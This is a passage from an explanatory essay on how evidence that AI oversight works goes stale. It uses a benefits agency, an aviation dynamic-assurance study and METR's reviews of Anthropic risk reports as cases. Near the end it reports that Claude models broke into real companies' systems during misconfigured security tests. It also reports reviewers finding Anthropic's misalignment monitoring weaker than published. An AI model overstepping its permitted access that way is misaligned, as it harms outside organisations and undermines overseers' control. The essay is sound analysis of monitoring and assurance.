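If the agency rents its model, the supplier may change the model without renaming it. To detect this, the agency can rerun the same 200 old claims every week and compare the recommendations with earlier ones. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the agency first needs to know how much the recommendations vary when nothing has changed.

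When a change invalidates the record, the agency no longer knows whether the control works. For a quick check, it can plant 50 cases with known errors. If caseworkers catch 35, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 56% to 81%. That rules out a collapse in the catch rate, but the agency still needs the audit because real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones.

The record for the escalation rule shows how evidence goes stale:

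| | Record signed in May | The agency in October |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Specialists receive at least 45% of the claims that need them | The same claim is still on the agency's website |
| Evidence | Escalation recall of 60% (48% to 73%), from elusion tests in January to March | No tests since June, because the officers are helping with a backlog |
| Claims a month | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Claims escalated | 600, all those above a fixed score | 600, those with the highest scores |
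| Model | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Expiry date | 31 August | Passed |

Everything in the May record was true when the agency signed it. But even if the new model ranks claims as well as the old one, escalation recall is now about 44%, just below the level promised on the website. The doubling of claims should have voided the record in the summer. A simple program could have detected this by comparing each record with the system's current settings every night, and could have marked the statement on the website as out of date.

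### Dynamic assurance

Dynamic assurance uses data from daily operation to keep revising the argument that a system is safe enough. This is more gradual than an expiry date, which treats evidence as sound one day and worthless the next. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) present a version they developed for aviation at NASA's Ames Research Center. They want it to detect "practical drift", which happens when an organisation loosens its controls a little to work faster, has no accidents, and takes this as a sign that the risk hasn't changed. They compare the drift to driving with the traffic when everyone is speeding.

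The example is an aircraft that taxis by itself along a runway. A neural network estimates its position from optical sensors, and a controller keeps it near the centreline. The danger is that the aircraft runs off the side of the runway. Several barriers are meant to prevent this. One disengages the neural network when it can't be trusted, for example because something obscures the runway markings, and the last is emergency braking.

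Before launch, the barrier that disengages the network works in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. The operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the barrier acts, because this gets more aircraft through. In the next ten taxi operations, the barrier fails four times by the original standard. If it worked s times in t tests before launch and y times in n operations since, the updated estimate is

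$$\frac{s+y}{t+n} = \frac{24+6}{32+10} \approx 71\%$$

This follows from Bayes' theorem if the tests and the operations are independent observations of the same success rate. Denney and Pai insist that the operator keep counting failures by the original standard. If the operator adopted a looser standard, the failures would disappear from the data just as the risk increased.

Feeding the new estimate into a model of how the hazards and barriers combine raises the calculated probability of running off the side from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, or about 1.5 times the approved level. The risk category is still "low", so a manager who checked only the category would see no change. When the operator also delays the emergency braking, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, which is 15 times the approved level and no longer acceptable. The probability could rise this much without any aircraft having left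 the runway.

The benefits agency could calculate the same ratio. Suppose it shortens the review, and the catch rate falls from 70% to 60%. Wrong decisions rise from 216 to 256 a month, or 1.2 times the baseline. The agency then gives the AI harder claims, which raises the AI's error rate from 4% to 6%. Wrong decisions rise to 334 a month, 1.5 times the baseline, although each change may have looked tolerable when managers approved it.

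The aviation example also contains a mistake. It counts six successes for the barrier in ten operations, but the markings are obscured only four times. The barrier can succeed only when the aircraft needs it. If the markings were obscured all ten times, that hazard is more common than in the example. If they were obscured four times, the barrier failed every time, and its updated success rate is 67% instead of 71%. An agency could easily make the same mistake by counting every correct decision as a successful review when 24 out of 25 recommendations were right to begin with.

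Old evidence can also hide a sudden failure. Suppose caseworkers correct only 16 of the 40 AI errors in April's audit. April's catch rate is then 40%, with an interval of 26% to 55%, so the claim of 60% is almost certainly false. But if the agency adds April to the earlier results, as the formula does, the total is 100 of 160, or 62.5%, and the claim still appears to hold. Counting the earlier results at half weight gives 58%. The agency could choose such a weight in advance, but it should also look at each new month separately.

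Dynamic assurance requires an organisation to have a model of how its controls combine to prevent harm, a target for each control, and an exact definition of failure. The organisation must also record how often each control was needed and how often it failed. Denney and Pai want every measurable part of the safety argument to have an indicator, and every indicator to have a place in the argument. Most benefits agencies would struggle to produce the model, since few have written down how their controls fit together.

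The method is also largely unproven. Denney and Pai have built a prototype that imports data and updates the indicators, but the numbers in their example are illustrative. The prototype uses single best estimates and ignores their uncertainty, which is large after ten taxi operations. The example covers one set of conditions (a wet runway at dusk, with low visibility and no crosswind), and the framework doesn't yet handle replacing one barrier with another. Denney and Pai also acknowledge doubts about whether anyone can credibly calculate the probability of very rare accidents, but they hope that comparing today's risk with the approved level will be more reliable than the absolute figures.

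### After an indicator crosses its threshold

The agency should withdraw its claim on the day an indicator crosses the threshold, without waiting to learn the cause. It should remove the claim from its website and tell everyone who relies on it, such as a manager who agreed to fewer audits because the agency said the review was working. If the alarm turns out to be false, the agency can restore the claim with fresh evidence.

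The next step is to limit the harm. For a fleet of self-driving cars, Ratiu and colleagues describe restrictions that range from lowering speeds to shrinking the permitted area to taking every car off the road. How fast the company must act depends on how much the risk has grown and how many cars are driving. If a failed review raises the number of wrong decisions from 216 to 696 a month, that adds about 23 each working day, so the agency must act within days.

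Whether switching off the AI is the safest response depends on what replaces it. If caseworkers deciding alone get 5% of claims wrong, the agency will make 500 wrong decisions a month. That is fewer than with the failed review but more than the 400 it would make by accepting every recommendation. If the review failed because caseworkers have lost their skill, their error rate may be higher than 5%. The agency should therefore measure the error rate of its fallback before it needs it. It might also stop using the AI for only the type of claim where the errors occur, or have a second officer check every refusal.

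To find the cause, the agency can compare the date the errors began with its log of changes to the model, the staff and the rules. It can also check whether the errors cluster in one team or one type of claim. Until it knows the cause, it can't know whether a repair has worked.

The agency then has to reopen old decisions. The search starts from the last good evidence, because the control could have failed at any time between then and the alarm. Suppose caseworkers passed the seeded test at the end of April, nobody ran it in May, and they failed it at the end of June. The agency made 20,000 decisions in those two months. If the caseworkers' review failed at the start of May, 1,392 of those decisions are wrong.

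Re-deciding all 20,000 cases would take more than 8,300 hours. The officers should first audit 300 of May's decisions, enough to tell a working review from one that has failed this badly. If the review failed only in June, the search will take half as long.

If May was bad too, the agency can start with the 6,000 refusals, because a wrong refusal may leave a family without money for rent. About 696 of the refusals would be wrong. An AI judge that flags 80% of wrong decisions and 5% of correct ones would flag about 822 files. Officers could re-decide these in about 340 hours and would find 557 of the wrong refusals. The other 139 would be among the 5,178 files the judge didn't flag, so the agency should write to all of those claimants and offer a new decision without an appeal.

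Anthropic's search for incidents in its own records shows how a search of past records can miss cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. It used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some.

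Anthropic noticed the gap in August, while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and their risks. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

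Finding the known cases again is a useful test of a search, much like catching seeded cases, but four out of four is a small sample. A search that finds only half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and the people who designed this search already knew what the four looked like. An elusion test, which checks a random sample of the transcripts that the first pass set aside, would give better evidence of what the search missed.

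### What the law requires

In the European Union, an AI system that helps a public authority decide who qualifies for essential benefits counts as high-risk under the AI Act. Article 14 requires the provider, the organisation that develops the system, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.

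Under Article 26 of the text adopted in 2024, the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Article 72 of the same text requires providers to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its life.

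These duties don't apply to the benefits agency yet. An amending regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, but left the human oversight requirements unchanged, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The rules on telling people they are dealing with an AI took effect in August 2026. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), an agency that substantially modifies a purchased system, or puts it to a new high-risk use, also takes on the provider's duties.

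The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), she argues that Brussels has only given itself more time. But the act arguably requires too little of human review. These articles set no minimum catch rate and no expiry date for tests of the review. An agency could appoint trained caseworkers, give them an override button and keep every log without anyone checking whether the caseworkers caught any errors. Six months of logs may also be too little for a look-back if a failure goes unnoticed for longer.

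US federal agencies have had to meet similar requirements sooner. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which classifies an AI system as "high-impact" if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memo required agencies to test such systems before launch, assess their impact, keep monitoring them, train the staff involved, provide human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, after which they had to stop using any system that fell short unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

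The memo told agencies to watch for changes in the system, its data and the context of its use. These changes should also void an evidence record. Like the EU articles, the memo left agencies to decide how good the human review had to be. It doesn't bind state agencies or private companies.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

An organisation may judge its own evidence records generously, so it helps if an outsider checks whether the evidence supports the claim. METR has done this for Anthropic's published reports on the risk that its models contribute to a catastrophe.

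METR (2026) first examined the claim in Anthropic's February report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model.

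Anthropic's next report, *Risk Report* (2026), covers its models as of 15 July 2026. One part concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The report breaks its argument into eight numbered claims, lists limitations and has an appendix on how Anthropic monitors internal use of its models. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, up from "very low" in the previous report.

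Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), tested that conclusion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. In likelihood-ratio terms, much of the evidence might have looked the same if the models had been dangerous. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to believe that its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

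How long a claim of low risk holds depends on what keeps the risk low. A claim based on safeguards may still hold for a somewhat stronger model, but one based on the models' limited abilities expires when a more capable model arrives.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the argument but couldn't check the data behind it. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes that didn't alter the conclusions. The company has since announced more access for independent evaluators, and METR expects different terms for future reviews.

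Giving an outside reviewer more access doesn't automatically give the public more evidence. METR saw extensive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. According to the assessment, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of that evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

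The August report also describes a control that failed unnoticed. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, and revised an earlier risk rating for chemical and biological weapons as a result. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, points out that the company hadn't known about the gap when it made the earlier rating. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting a published claim, but for months that claim had relied on a control that wasn't fully working.

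In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra doubts that outsiders can verify much yet. She argues that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Anthropic's report partly supports her. It names the models and the date it covers, but many of its claims use terms such as "unlikely" or "somewhat likely", which no single measurement could contradict. The benefits agency's claims are easier to check because two officers can usually work out the right answer from a file.

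Narrower claims about AI companies' controls would be easier to test. A company could report what share of planted misbehaviour its monitoring caught, for which model and in which month, and let an outside evaluator choose the planted examples.
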